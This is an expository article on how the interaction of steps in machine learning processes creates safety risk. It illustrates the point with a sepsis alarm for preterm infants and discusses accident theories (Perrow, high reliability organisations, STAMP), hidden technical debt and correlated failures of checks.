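# Process complexity in machine learning systems and the safety risk it creates

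## What a machine learning process is, and three levels of complexity

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer fits a mathematical model to examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be falling ill, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians in camera images. The model is always one step in a larger process, in which sensors take measurements, other software stores and transmits them, and a person or a machine acts on the result. Process complexity comes from the number of steps, their dependence on one another, their timing, and the feedback from later steps to earlier ones. It matters for safety because the way the steps interact can harm people even when every step does what its designers specified.

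A machine learning component is a trained model by itself, with its inputs and outputs. The machine learning process is the full sequence of technical and human steps through which people use the component, from data collection to action and feedback. The European Union's AI Act makes a related distinction between an AI model and an AI system, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon note in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI. An AI system in the legal sense is still a machine, but a machine learning process also includes people, such as the doctor who reads the output and the clerk who typed in the data.

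### Loss, hazard, risk and reliability

A loss is an outcome that people must avoid, such as a death, an injury or a missed diagnosis. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are unfavourable. Rismani and colleagues give the example of builders repairing a roof. The loss is a worker's death, and the hazard is the chance of a fall from a steep, unfenced edge. A hazard belongs to a system whose boundary encloses what the people in charge can change. The company can fence its own roof but not the neighbour's, so only its own roof is inside the boundary.

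McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Safety is therefore partly a social judgement, because people decide which risks are unacceptable. Civil aviation limits catastrophic events to one per billion flying hours. For AI, there is often no agreement even on which outcomes count as harm. McDermid and colleagues include only physical injury and damage to health, while Rismani and colleagues count the violation of anything a stakeholder values as a loss, including privacy and professional reputation. For a medical alarm the difference is small, since the patient's life and health are the main concern under both definitions.

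Reliability is different from safety. In ordinary engineering usage, a part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. A reliable part can still sit in an unsafe system. For example, an alarm that sounds at exactly the specified value protects nobody if the value is wrong or if nobody is free to respond. A part can also be unreliable but fairly safe, like a lift door sensor that often breaks but always stops the lift when it does.

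McDermid and colleagues use the term systemic failure for a failure of the whole that is distinct from the failure of any part. One of their examples is the regulatory failure behind an outbreak of E. coli in Germany, in which infected beansprouts entered the food supply although they had undergone the required tests. They do not class an accident as systemic if a tyre bursts on landing because a badly made brake component seized.

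The distinction rests on the idea of an emergent property, which is a property of the whole that comes from interactions between the parts and cannot be predicted from each part alone. McDermid and colleagues go further and say that the behaviour of a complex system is unpredictable even from knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Taken literally, this would make such a system's failures unforeseeable by definition. Yet they think that simulations with pilots could have revealed the unsafe behaviour of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The weaker definition is more useful because, under it, whether a failure was foreseeable remains a question of fact.

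### A sepsis alarm for preterm infants

Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that newborns, especially preterm infants, pick up from their surroundings after the first days of life. Its early signs resemble those of other newborn conditions, and laboratory tests tend to confirm it late, so doctors often start antibiotics on suspicion, despite their side effects. According to a figure cited by Rismani and colleagues, 39% of neonatal sepsis cases in high-income countries end in significant disability or death despite active treatment.

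A Dutch hospital team set out to warn doctors earlier. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model*, went through the records of very preterm infants admitted between 2008 and 2019 and matched 292 who had late-onset sepsis to 1,497 who did not. They tried three kinds of model on heart rate and blood oxygen data. The one whose overall accuracy they report is a logistic regression, which Rismani and colleagues describe more loosely as linear regression. It is linear in that it adds up weighted inputs:

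z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a feature, a number that summarises the infant's heart rate or oxygen readings. Each b is a weight fitted to past cases, and p is the estimated probability of sepsis, a score between 0 and 1. Raising one feature by one unit while holding the others fixed multiplies the estimated odds of sepsis by e raised to that feature's weight. Anyone with the weights can therefore work out why a given infant scored high. Medical experts who reviewed the features' contributions judged the algorithm clinically relevant.

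When doctors first suspected infection, the model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.73. This means that a randomly chosen infected infant would score higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The process around this model begins with a bedside monitor that measures heart rate and oxygen saturation. The hospital's electronic record stores a value for every minute. Once an hour, the model turns the stored values into a score. The system sends an alert if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

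Van den Berg and colleagues replayed the infants' entire hospital stays with several thresholds. They set a limit of three alarms a day because staff who hear too many alarms tend to stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Within that limit, the model would have flagged at least 47% of the infected infants before any doctor suspected infection. The other infected infants, up to 53%, would have had no early warning even with every part of the software working.

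The number of alarms the staff hear depends on the number of infants as well as the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one hourly score in twenty sets off a false alarm. Each infant then produces 1.2 false alarms a day, and a ward of twenty infants produces an average of one every hour. A ward of two would produce one every ten hours, with the same AUC.

The alert next reaches a nurse. This step is illustrative, because Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their diagram to keep it simple, though they expected both to be involved in clinical use. On a ward, a nurse would probably hear the alarm first, check for a slipped sensor, and decide whether to call a doctor at once or wait an hour for the next score.

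The published description resumes with the doctor, who interprets the alert and may order a blood culture, a test that grows bacteria from a blood sample. The final result can take two days. Treatment often cannot wait that long, so the doctor may have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before the result arrives. A late diagnosis or unnecessary antibiotics can harm the infant.

Finally, the episode produces data that could be used to retrain the model, though the retraining described here is again an illustration. For their training data, van den Berg and colleagues used the time of a positive blood culture as a proxy for the onset of disease, and they tried to exclude any variable that would reveal a doctor's existing suspicion. That is sound practice with records from before the alarm existed. Once doctors order cultures because the alarm went off, it helps determine which infants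 are tested and when, and so which infants enter the next training set as cases. An infant with a low score who recovers without a test is recorded as healthy. The developers would then be fitting their next model partly to the effects of the current one.

This describes the model's intended use. When Rismani and colleagues analysed it, the model was running in shadow mode, producing scores in the hospital while doctors diagnosed without them. Their main conclusion is therefore based on the structure of the process, not on a recorded injury. They reason that even if an audit of the model alone found acceptable accuracy and fairness, an infant could still die because a doctor overtrusted or misread an imperfect alert.

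### Technical, process and organisational complexity

Technical complexity is complexity inside the model, the software and the hardware. It rises with the opacity of a model, the number of models and the size of the input space. The sepsis alarm has little of it, since it uses one model, two vital signs and a list of weights. A more elaborate model might not have been much more accurate. *Machine learning models for early sepsis recognition* (2019) compared several methods on another set of infant records, and logistic regression came close to the best performer in every analysis. It was also the most resistant to overfitting, the error of matching quirks in the training data that do not recur. The researchers instead expected trouble in turning a model that works on old records into an effective clinical tool.

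Process complexity, as defined above, includes the steps that people carry out. The sepsis alarm has ten steps from monitor to new training data, and three of them (the choice of threshold, the nurse's check and the doctor's reading) depend on human judgement. The steps also run at different speeds, with a reading every minute, a score every hour and a culture result after up to two days. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "tight coupling" for cases where one step depends on another with little slack to stop a fault from spreading.

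The number of steps is only a rough guide to a process's complexity. McDermid and colleagues hold that complexity depends on the nature of the interactions and has little to do with size. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of cells following a few fixed rules produces patterns nobody wrote into it. By the same reasoning, two steps that feed back into each other can be harder to predict than ten in sequence. In the sepsis alarm, the feedback from treatment to training data probably deserves more attention than the number of steps.

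Organisational complexity comes from the teams, suppliers, incentives and regulators that design, run and oversee the process. The sepsis model involves the people who collected the data, the manager of the hospital database, the data scientists, the doctors, the hospital's management and the rules on medical privacy. The same people collected and processed the data, which reduces the number of handovers. In a commercial version, the formula for p would be the same, but three companies could supply the monitor, the record system and the model, and each could update its product without telling the other two.

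An organisation can also change the process by changing its rules. Rismani and colleagues drew two control diagrams of the alarm's clinical use, one for a hospital that lets doctors ignore it and one for a hospital that runs the same code but requires doctors to use it. In the first diagram, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is a source of information, while in the second, the alarm is above the doctor and constrains what the doctor does.

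The three levels can thus vary independently. The sepsis model is easy to understand, but the process around it is not, because nobody can work out from the model's weights how likely a tired doctor is to dismiss the fourth alarm of a night. In another case from the same study, researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward, to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. The algorithm is technically more complex than the sepsis alarm, but the process is simpler in operation because no nurse or doctor stands between the algorithm and the pump. This simpler process is not necessarily safer, since it lacks a person who might have caught a wrong dose.

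Technical and process complexity can vary independently, but an increase in the first can lead to an increase in the second. If the hospital replaced the logistic regression with an opaque model, the doctor's step would become harder, because the doctor could no longer see which readings had driven the score. The hospital might then add a step in which a second program explains the first, and it would need somebody to answer for that program as well.

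### Two published schemes

The three levels are a convenient way to sort evidence. They do not come from a standard, and other people who have worked on the same problem have sorted the evidence differently.

McDermid and colleagues wrote their framework for a safety programme that the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation had set up. It covers complex systems of every kind, from air traffic control to the supply of masks in the COVID-19 pandemic, and has three layers:

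- Governance consists of laws, standards and softer rules, through which authorities express how much residual risk society will accept.
- Management coordinates design, operation and maintenance, including supply chains and work that crosses company boundaries.
- The task-and-technical layer holds the technology with its safety analysis and monitoring, and also the tasks of users and operators. It includes people who take part unwillingly or without knowing it.

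In each layer, the framework traces a path from causes of complexity, through their consequences, to systemic failures. Controls at design time and during operation can interrupt the path, and exacerbating factors, such as the lack of any coordinating authority, make control harder. Burton (2021), in *Automated driving and safety*, gives examples from road vehicles. In the governance layer, multiple jurisdictions and politicised decisions lead to conflicting aims in regulation, and the resulting failure is that an unsafe system goes into use with too little accountability. In the task-and-technical layer, supervising an automated vehicle is dull, so the supervisor grows complacent and does not react when the automation goes wrong. A doctor who relies on the sepsis alarm, and assumes a patient is well when it does not sound, would be on a similar path.

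McDermid and colleagues argue that interactions between the layers are a major cause of complexity and can produce failures that nobody could predict or control from within a single layer. If they are right, a safety assessment confined to one layer will miss some hazards however well it is done. The support for this claim is qualitative. The team drew the framework from the literature, consultation with stakeholders, and case studies of accidents and incidents, and calls it a first iteration. At two workshops in 2020, 131 participants from 20 countries found it broadly helpful. This is decent evidence that people from different industries can use its terms to talk to each other, but it does not show whether assessors who use the layers find more hazards than those who do not. The team also says the framework would need more explicit links between its elements before anyone could use it for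 analysis.

The other scheme is narrower. In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) ask what determines whether engineers can make a convincing safety case, also known as an assurance argument, for a function based on machine learning. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the function is safe. Their answer is the training and test data, the complexity of the model, and the complexity of the task and its environment. Engineers who cannot master this complexity are left unsure whether they have specified the right safety requirements, how well the model performs, and how far to trust the argument itself.

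Burton and Herd treat each dimension as a continuum, so a single function can be simple on one and complex on another. The sepsis model is near the simple end of the model dimension but considerably further along the task and data dimensions, because it must detect a disease with unspecific signs using data from 292 cases with an indirect marker of onset. An even simpler model would not make the task or the data less complex. Their longer paper, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), also mentions a harder function, camera-based obstacle detection in automated vehicles. Engineers still dispute whether a convincing safety argument for that function is possible at all.

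The table sets both schemes beside the three levels. The matches are approximate.

| Level | McDermid and colleagues | Burton and Herd |
|---|---|---|
| Technical complexity | Technology within the task-and-technical layer | Complexity of the model; size and variety of the data |
| Process complexity | Tasks of users and operators within the task-and-technical layer; coordination within the management layer | Complexity of task and environment, in part; the way the data come about |
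| Organisational complexity | Management and governance layers | No counterpart |

The three levels match McDermid and colleagues' scheme least well at its lowest layer, which groups the model with the people who work with it. That layer includes both the sepsis alarm's legible formula and a doctor's misplaced trust in it, so the contrast that makes the example instructive is lost. Their scheme is finer at the top, where it separates the hospital that makes the alarm compulsory from the regulator that allowed it onto the ward.

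The main problem with Burton and Herd's account is that it covers too little. Their environment is the world that the function has to handle, which here means the infants and their varied illnesses. Nurses and doctors, who come after the output, fit only under a broader definition of the word, and suppliers and incentives have no category of their own. Data complexity also belongs to two levels. A blood culture result is a technical matter because it is an entry in a training table, but it is there only because a doctor decided to order the test.

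## Theories of why interacting steps cause accidents

Sociologists and engineers developed most of the theory of accidents in many-step systems by studying power stations, aircraft and ships, long before hospitals used learned models. They still disagree about whether such accidents are preventable, which leads to different advice about systems like the sepsis alarm.

### Normal accident theory

In 1979, over half of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Charles Perrow based a general theory on the case in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and later summarized it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. By his account, four things went wrong at the plant. Three had gone wrong before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the faults produced correct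 but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Typical signs are shared connections, feedback loops, and instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly. A chemical plant is complex in this sense because waste heat from one stage warms another. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

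The other property is tight coupling, or lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and only one method reaches the goal. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so one failed part can bring down the rest, but engineers can understand how. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. A summary of *Normal Accidents* written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality classes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

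Where both properties are present, small failures can combine, defeat the safeguards and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because the possibility is built into the system. Such accidents are rare, because the failures must combine in a particular way, but he holds that no amount of effort can eliminate them. Adding warnings and safeguards may even increase the danger, because they add parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow would rather simplify dangerous systems, loosen their coupling, shrink them or shut them down.

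Perrow also argues that a tightly coupled system needs central control, since only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and can respond at once. But if the system is also complex, the people close to the process need control too, because only they can make sense of odd combinations of small failures. He doubts that an organisation can have both central and local control.

The theory is hard to test. Perrow used his own judgement to place whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, and he admitted that he might have inferred their positions partly from how often they had accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the chart matches the record poorly. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous quarter, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated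 by accident. Mining ranks low on the chart but has a bad record. Perrow could reply that he predicted rare accidents, but without a stated rate, that prediction is compatible with almost any record. Comparing plants within one industry would be more informative. Perrow cites one such study, of petroleum plants, and reports that it supports his theory.

### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers started instead from organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, and asked what they had in common. Later work in this tradition listed five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to day-to-day operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to experience. These organisations also duplicate important checks and let people at the front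 line make decisions; on a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

This is also an answer to Perrow's dilemma. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that such an organisation centralises its goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

Leveson and colleagues find the evidence for this reply weak. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not show that the habits had caused the records. The systems they studied were also less tightly coupled than they supposed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather.

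The sailor's authority also works because aborting a landing is nearly always safe on a carrier, where there is little other traffic. But at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. In a neonatal ward, neither response to the sepsis alarm is always safe, because a doctor who ignores it may leave an infection untreated and one who obeys it may give antibiotics to a healthy infant.

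The theories may conflict partly because each describes a different period in an organisation's life, an argument that Williams and Yampolskiy relay from Shrivastava and colleagues. At first, people follow the procedures and the high-reliability account fits. Then they drift away from the written rules, because shortcuts save effort and nothing bad happens. When an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, they no longer can, and a normal accident follows. On a ward, nurses might learn that most night alarms come from slipped sensors and stop calling the doctor, which would save time until several infants caught the same infection one night.

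### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, by contrast, assume that an accident starts with a failure.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

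Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst begins with the losses to avoid and draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, which can be programs, operators, managers or regulators. Each controller acts on the level below and receives feedback from it. An accident happens when control is inadequate, for instance because a controller gives the wrong command, gives no command, or relies on an inaccurate model of the process. The lander's software had to keep the engines running until touchdown, but its feedback could not distinguish a leg unfolding from contact with the ground.

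The same analysis applies to organisations. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, different people made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Leveson and colleagues, drawing on an earlier analysis by Jens Rasmussen, describe how each decision could look correct to the people making it, although nobody knew how the decisions would combine.

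On the neonatal ward, the doctor controls the treatment and relies partly on the alarm for feedback. When the alarm is silent, the infant may be well, or the score may be just below a threshold that somebody raised so that staff would get fewer alarms. If the doctor cannot tell which, control is inadequate even though every part works.

In hindsight, an analyst can describe almost any accident as inadequate control, so a good fit with past accidents does little to confirm STAMP. A more useful test is whether people who use STAMP find hazards in advance that others miss. Leveson built the hazard analysis method STPA on STAMP to find such hazards.

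*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, recommends STAMP but leaves open whether it suits systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. STAMP probably suits them in part, because an analyst can ask what happens if the sepsis score is wrong without knowing why it would be wrong. However, somebody has to test the model to find out for which infants the score is likely to be wrong, since the analysis will not show this.

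### Predictions for machine learning

If Perrow is right, a learned model is most dangerous where its output leads quickly and automatically to an action. An opaque model makes a system harder to understand, and automation takes away the time to intervene. He would then worry more about the artificial pancreas than the sepsis alarm, because a nurse responding to the alarm can check the sensor or wait for the next score. He would also expect little from a second program that explains the first. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that a misleading explanation from an AI system could add to operators' confusion, as two disagreeing pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island.

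The high-reliability view implies that the same model can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another, depending on how staff treat small irregularities. But the organisations it takes as examples knew their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. Aircraft carriers have had only a few major changes in about 75 years. If a supplier retrains a model every month, staff lose the stability that their experience depends on. The theory therefore supports using machine learning mainly where hospitals keep a model fixed for long periods.

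STAMP predicts accidents in which the model performs exactly as well as its tests indicated. The cause would be a missing instruction or missing feedback, such as a threshold that nobody reviewed. Analysts could find many of these gaps before anyone was hurt.

The theories disagree most clearly about whether to add another check. Perrow expects it to add complexity, while the high-reliability researchers count duplicated checks among the reasons for good safety records. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary, Leveson holds that an added control helps if designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system rather than adding it as an afterthought. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, since it can reduce both risk and complexity.

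### Chains, combinations and checks

Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, helps to show what is at stake. Suppose a process has eight steps, each works 99% of the time, and their faults are independent. The probability that all eight work is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923

If a process has eight steps and each fails independently in one run out of 100, about 7.7% of runs contain at least one fault. If the process runs every hour, that is nearly two faulty runs a day. For 99% of runs to be free of faults, each step could fail in only about one run out of 800.

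*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines", where a success probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Each step in the example has two nines, but the whole chain has only about 1.1.

Assuming the faults are independent does little harm in this calculation. If they tend to occur in the same runs, fewer runs are affected, and the chain works up to 99% of the time. If they never coincide, it works 92% of the time, which is hardly worse than if they were independent. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only accidents in which a step fails, which leaves out cases like the Mars Polar Lander, where every step would have passed.

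To look for accidents of that kind, engineers have to consider the steps together. Eight steps form 28 pairs:

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

The number of combinations of two or more steps is much larger. Each step is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. Taking away the empty set and the eight single steps leaves

2⁸ − 8 − 1 = 247

Eight steps form 28 pairs, which a team can discuss one by one. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), an essay on combining learned models, reports that software engineers commonly inspect pairs in this way. A ninth step adds only eight pairs but raises the number of combinations of two or more steps to 502. The ten steps of the sepsis alarm form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations. Most of these are harmless, so the figures count places to look for hazards. Inspecting pairs can miss an accident that needs more than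 two steps, and the accident at Three Mile Island needed four failures at once.

Independence matters far more when a second step is there to catch what the first one missed. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of infected infants. The probability that both miss the same infant is the probability that the first misses it, multiplied by the probability that the second misses an infant the first has already missed. If the checks are independent, that is

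0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But if the second check misses 60% of the infants that the first one missed, it is

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Among 1,000 infected infants, the two checks together would miss 60 instead of 10. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because the second check can still miss 100 infants overall, including 60 that the first missed and 40 that the first caught.

Two learned models are likely to fail together if they share data. If a hospital's records include few infants who had sepsis without changes in heart rate, two models trained on those records will both have too few such cases to learn from, even if their mathematics differs. If the records label some infected infants as healthy because nobody ordered a culture, both models will learn the same mistake. Bad readings from a shared monitor can make both models wrong on the same night. A human check may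 not be independent either, because a doctor who has seen a low score may examine the infant less closely.

The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for one of its rubber seals, called O-rings. Leveson and colleagues recount that the first seal's failure led to the second's, and that having a backup had helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. Kroll and colleagues describe a wider habit of multiplying small failure probabilities and then ignoring the tiny result. Engineers had calculated that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design would average 10,000 years between failures.

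### Entanglement, feedback and undeclared users

Perrow's signs of complexity come from machinery. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, describes related problems in software that learns. The paper is mainly about the cost of maintenance, and it draws on the engineers' experience, without experiments or counts of incidents. Researchers have since tested some of its claims on chains of models. The examples below use the sepsis alarm to illustrate the mechanisms, but they are invented.

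The engineers call the central problem entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets a model's input weights together, so a change in one input can alter how the model uses the rest. Suppose a new monitor makes the heart rate signal noisier. When the hospital retrains the model, the heart rate features will probably lose weight and the oxygen features gain it. A slipped oxygen sensor that once had little effect on the score can now change it substantially, although nobody touched the sensor or its software.

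Even correcting an error can cause harm. If the old monitor always displayed oxygen levels slightly too low, the model will have adjusted to that during training. When the manufacturer fixes the error, the model rates every infant as slightly healthier and raises fewer alarms, so the ward gets less warning even though the monitor is more accurate. The alarm threshold can cause a similar problem, because the same number may produce far more or far fewer alarms after the model is retrained.

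Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades. A team that has a model for one problem may handle a slightly different problem by training a small second model to correct the first model's output. A hospital might do this to extend the alarm to older infants. Because the second model is fitted to the first model's errors, improving the first can make the combined output worse. After adding several corrections this way, the team may be unable to improve any one model without making the whole system worse.

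Improving one of two parallel models can also make the pair worse. Combining models often works because they make different mistakes. Suppose retraining reduces the first sepsis check's misses from 10% to 8% of infected infants, but the second check now misses 90% of the infants the first one misses, up from 60%. The pair then misses 7.2% of infected infants, up from 6%.

Feedback loops arise when a model affects the data it later receives. The sepsis alarm affects its own training data by influencing which infants doctors test, which Sculley and colleagues call a direct loop. They suggest adding some randomness, or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. A website can add randomness by showing some visitors a random advertisement. Since a hospital can hardly choose at random which sick infants to test, it could more plausibly collect comparison data from a ward that does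 not yet have the alarm.

Hidden loops are harder to find because two systems influence each other only through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models trade on the same market. Suppose a second device on the ward automatically adjusts an infant's oxygen supply to keep the blood oxygen level steady. It would smooth out the dips that the sepsis model treats as a warning. If doctors changed the device's settings in response to the sepsis score, each system would alter the other's input. No cable or code would connect them, so a diagram of the hospital's software would show no link.

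A model can also have undeclared users, which are programs or people that use its output without its developers' knowledge. The hospital's planning office might start using the sepsis scores in the database to decide how many nurses each shift needs. If the model were then retrained and gave lower scores on average, the office would schedule fewer nurses. Sculley and colleagues call this kind of dependence a hidden tight coupling. They recommend restricting access to a model's output, because engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient.

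### The missing specification

Ordinary software also has parts that depend on each other, and engineers have long controlled that dependence with specifications. A specification defines the correct output for every permitted input. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with an income tax program in which one module calculates the taxable income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each result is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income module, and the deductions module is still correct. Repairing one module may expose an old error elsewhere, but it does not make a correct program incorrect.

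A programmer who works on the deductions needs to know the income module's specification, but not how the module works inside. If every module meets its specification, and the specifications are compatible, engineers can infer that the whole program is correct without testing every combination.

Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write down the rule that links inputs to correct outputs, so a learned model comes with no guarantee that each output is correct. For example, if a model gives an infant a sepsis score of 0.31, nobody can say whether that score was right. The developers can only report how well the scores separated infected from uninfected infants on average, over a particular set of records.

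A model's average accuracy on test records cannot be combined with other models' averages the way specifications can be combined. The average holds for inputs that resemble the test records, and the steps before the model determine what the inputs look like. When one of those steps changes, the average may no longer apply, even if the model stays the same. The average also does not show which cases the model gets wrong. If two models check the same cases and each misses 10%, the share that both miss can be anywhere from zero to 10%.

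Kästner and colleagues nonetheless deny that the problem is fundamentally new. Specifications for ordinary software are often informal, incomplete or absent, and its modules interfere with each other too. They describe two add-ons for a blogging program. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code. Neither developer could have prevented this with a better specification without knowing about the other add-on, and there are too many add-ons to consider every combination.

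Their point is fair, but the conflict between the add-ons is easier to diagnose and fix. Once somebody notices it, a programmer can state it exactly and resolve it by setting the order in which the add-ons run. When two learned models perform badly together, engineers may see the problem but be unable to say which model is at fault.

Software engineers can use two remedies without foreseeing each interaction. Isolation limits what a component can affect, and a default rule resolves conflicts between components. For example, if several parts of an automated car propose different speeds, the car can always take the lowest. A default rule needs a safe option, as the sailor on the carrier had. The lowest speed is usually safe for a car, but neither the highest nor the lowest sepsis score is a safe default for an infant. A hospital could still use isolation, for instance by preventing other programs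 from reading the score.

### Whether anyone could have known

Writers on these hazards often assume that they are hard to anticipate. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is true of machine learning in particular, because the risks emerge from interactions among development choices, the context of use, the environment and the model's effects on its target. Joshua Kroll, a co-author of that paper, has a different emphasis in *Unsafe at any AUC*, written with Smart, Geiger and Jacobs. They call it a misconception that famous disasters were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions, and argue that people knew of the risks behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons.

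This weakens Perrow's theory less than it seems to, because he agrees that Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were avoidable. He blames them on large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and does not count them as system accidents. The dispute is over Three Mile Island. Kroll and colleagues list it as a case of scattered knowledge about the state of the plant's maintenance, while Perrow stresses that the designers had never conceived of some of the physical interactions involved. Both explanations can be right, since three of the four faults had occurred before but all four had never occurred together.

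It helps to separate hazards that nobody could have known about, hazards that somebody knew about but the decision-maker did not, and hazards that the decision-maker knew about and ignored.

Clear cases of unknowable hazards are rare. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a possible one in the self-adjusting industrial controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. A controller would run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. During the calm periods, its input varied too little for it to estimate the properties of the plant, so its internal settings drifted. Williams and Yampolskiy say the designers could not have predicted this, because it appeared only when a controller ran a real plant. Even so, the next generation of designers knew what to look for. The general type of problem becomes familiar after the first few cases, but the exact combination and timing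 usually remain unknowable.

Far more hazards are known to someone, but not to the person who makes the decision. The people who made the Zeebrugge decisions did not know about each other's choices, and the developer of a model does not know about its undeclared users. In the case of the automatic oxygen device, a doctor who knew how both systems worked would probably see at once that one hides the signs the other needs, but the engineers who built them might never meet. In Kroll and colleagues' main medical example, developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care, and used past spending as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias, but they did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

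Kroll and colleagues have strong evidence from outside AI for hazards that people knew about and ignored. Engineers repeatedly warned that a cold launch would endanger Challenger. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run and collapsed.

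Hindsight makes such cases look more common than they are. Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe. It had an accident shortly afterwards, and the inspectors returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. He notes that investigators do not examine plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Similarly, somebody can usually find a memo that predicted a disaster after it happens, but nobody counts the equally worried memos about things that never happened. Without that count, it is hard to say how easily a manager could have recognised the right memo beforehand.

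The claim that such hazards are hard to anticipate is therefore only partly right. It holds for the exact course of an accident and for a team that sees only its own step, but it is much weaker for a group that can see the whole process and has read about earlier failures. Kroll and colleagues make a stronger case that people can know about interactions than that decision-makers usually did.

The remedy depends on who knew what about the danger before the accident. If no one could have foreseen it, a hospital can keep some slack in the process so that staff have time to notice a strange pattern and stop. If the knowledge exists but is scattered, the makers of the oxygen device and the sepsis model need to compare designs before both reach the ward. Neither measure helps when managers have already read the warning. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object is not enough then, and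 that the organisation must agree in advance to treat certain objections as decisive.

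## Experiments on chains of models

The Google engineers who described entanglement relied on their own experience. Two later experiments, published in 2017 and 2021, measured entanglement. The models they used are now old, but the experiments still show clearly how to tell a fault in one model from a fault in how models fit together. Since 2025, researchers have asked similar questions about language models that pass text to one another.

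### Repairing a captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that uses three learned models to write one-sentence captions for photographs. The Visual Detector has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and lists those that seem to apply to the photograph, with a score for each. The Language Model turns those words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph. The Caption Reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and selects one.

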